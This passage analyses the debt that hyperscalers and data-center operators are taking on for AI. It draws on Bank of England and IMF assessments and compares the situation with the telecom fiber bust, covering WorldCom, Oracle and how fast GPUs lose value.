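The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all investment-grade company bonds worldwide. Hyperscalers, chipmakers and data center operators together are borrowing more than the UK government.

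Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in November and then recovered part of it. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank found little effect on other markets and judged the UK financial system resilient. That is encouraging evidence that the system can cope with a sudden fall in share prices, but it doesn't show what would happen if a large tenant stopped paying rent.

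In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) placed private credit among the vulnerabilities that are growing but may be less urgent than high government debt. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu had listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

Both institutions broadly agree that the financial system could probably absorb a fall in AI share prices alone, but that the danger grows if the fall coincides with trouble in government debt or a shortage of credit. However, official forecasters can miss a crisis, and they see only part of this debt.

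### A comparison with the telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable because they expected traffic to grow very quickly. When traffic grew more slowly than expected, prices collapsed and many of the companies went bankrupt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) said US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble of that period.

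| | Telecom bust | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the new capacity | less than 5 percent of US long-distance fiber, by common estimates | hyperscalers have pre-leased most of it |
| A large, heavily indebted company | WorldCom, about $41 billion of debt at its bankruptcy in 2002 | Oracle, $129.5 billion of debt in 2026 |
| Fall in US shares | S&P 500 down 49 percent in two and a half years | down 45 percent in 18 months in the Bank of England's scenario |

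The best reason to expect smaller losses than in the telecom bust is that AI chips are scarce, while most of the fiber laid then was unused. Most of the largest tenants are also far stronger financially than the telecom companies were, with debts of less than one year's EBITDA.

Oracle's debt is more than three times WorldCom's, or a little under twice as much after adjusting for inflation. WorldCom still had investment-grade ratings less than three months before it filed for bankruptcy, so a rating just above the cutoff gives lenders only limited reassurance. But WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of costs through accounting fraud, while Oracle has disclosed its large debts and lease commitments.

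Better equipment added to the telecom glut by letting each fiber carry far more data. More efficient AI models and chips could have a similar effect if demand for computing doesn't grow as fast as efficiency.

The comparison with fiber fails because GPUs lose their value much faster. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful a decade later, when online video and cloud computing created demand for it. By then, many of the original lenders had taken their losses, and the profit went to investors who had bought the networks cheaply. Data center buildings and grid connections could also remain useful until demand arrived, but a GPU that sat idle for ten years would be worth almost nothing.
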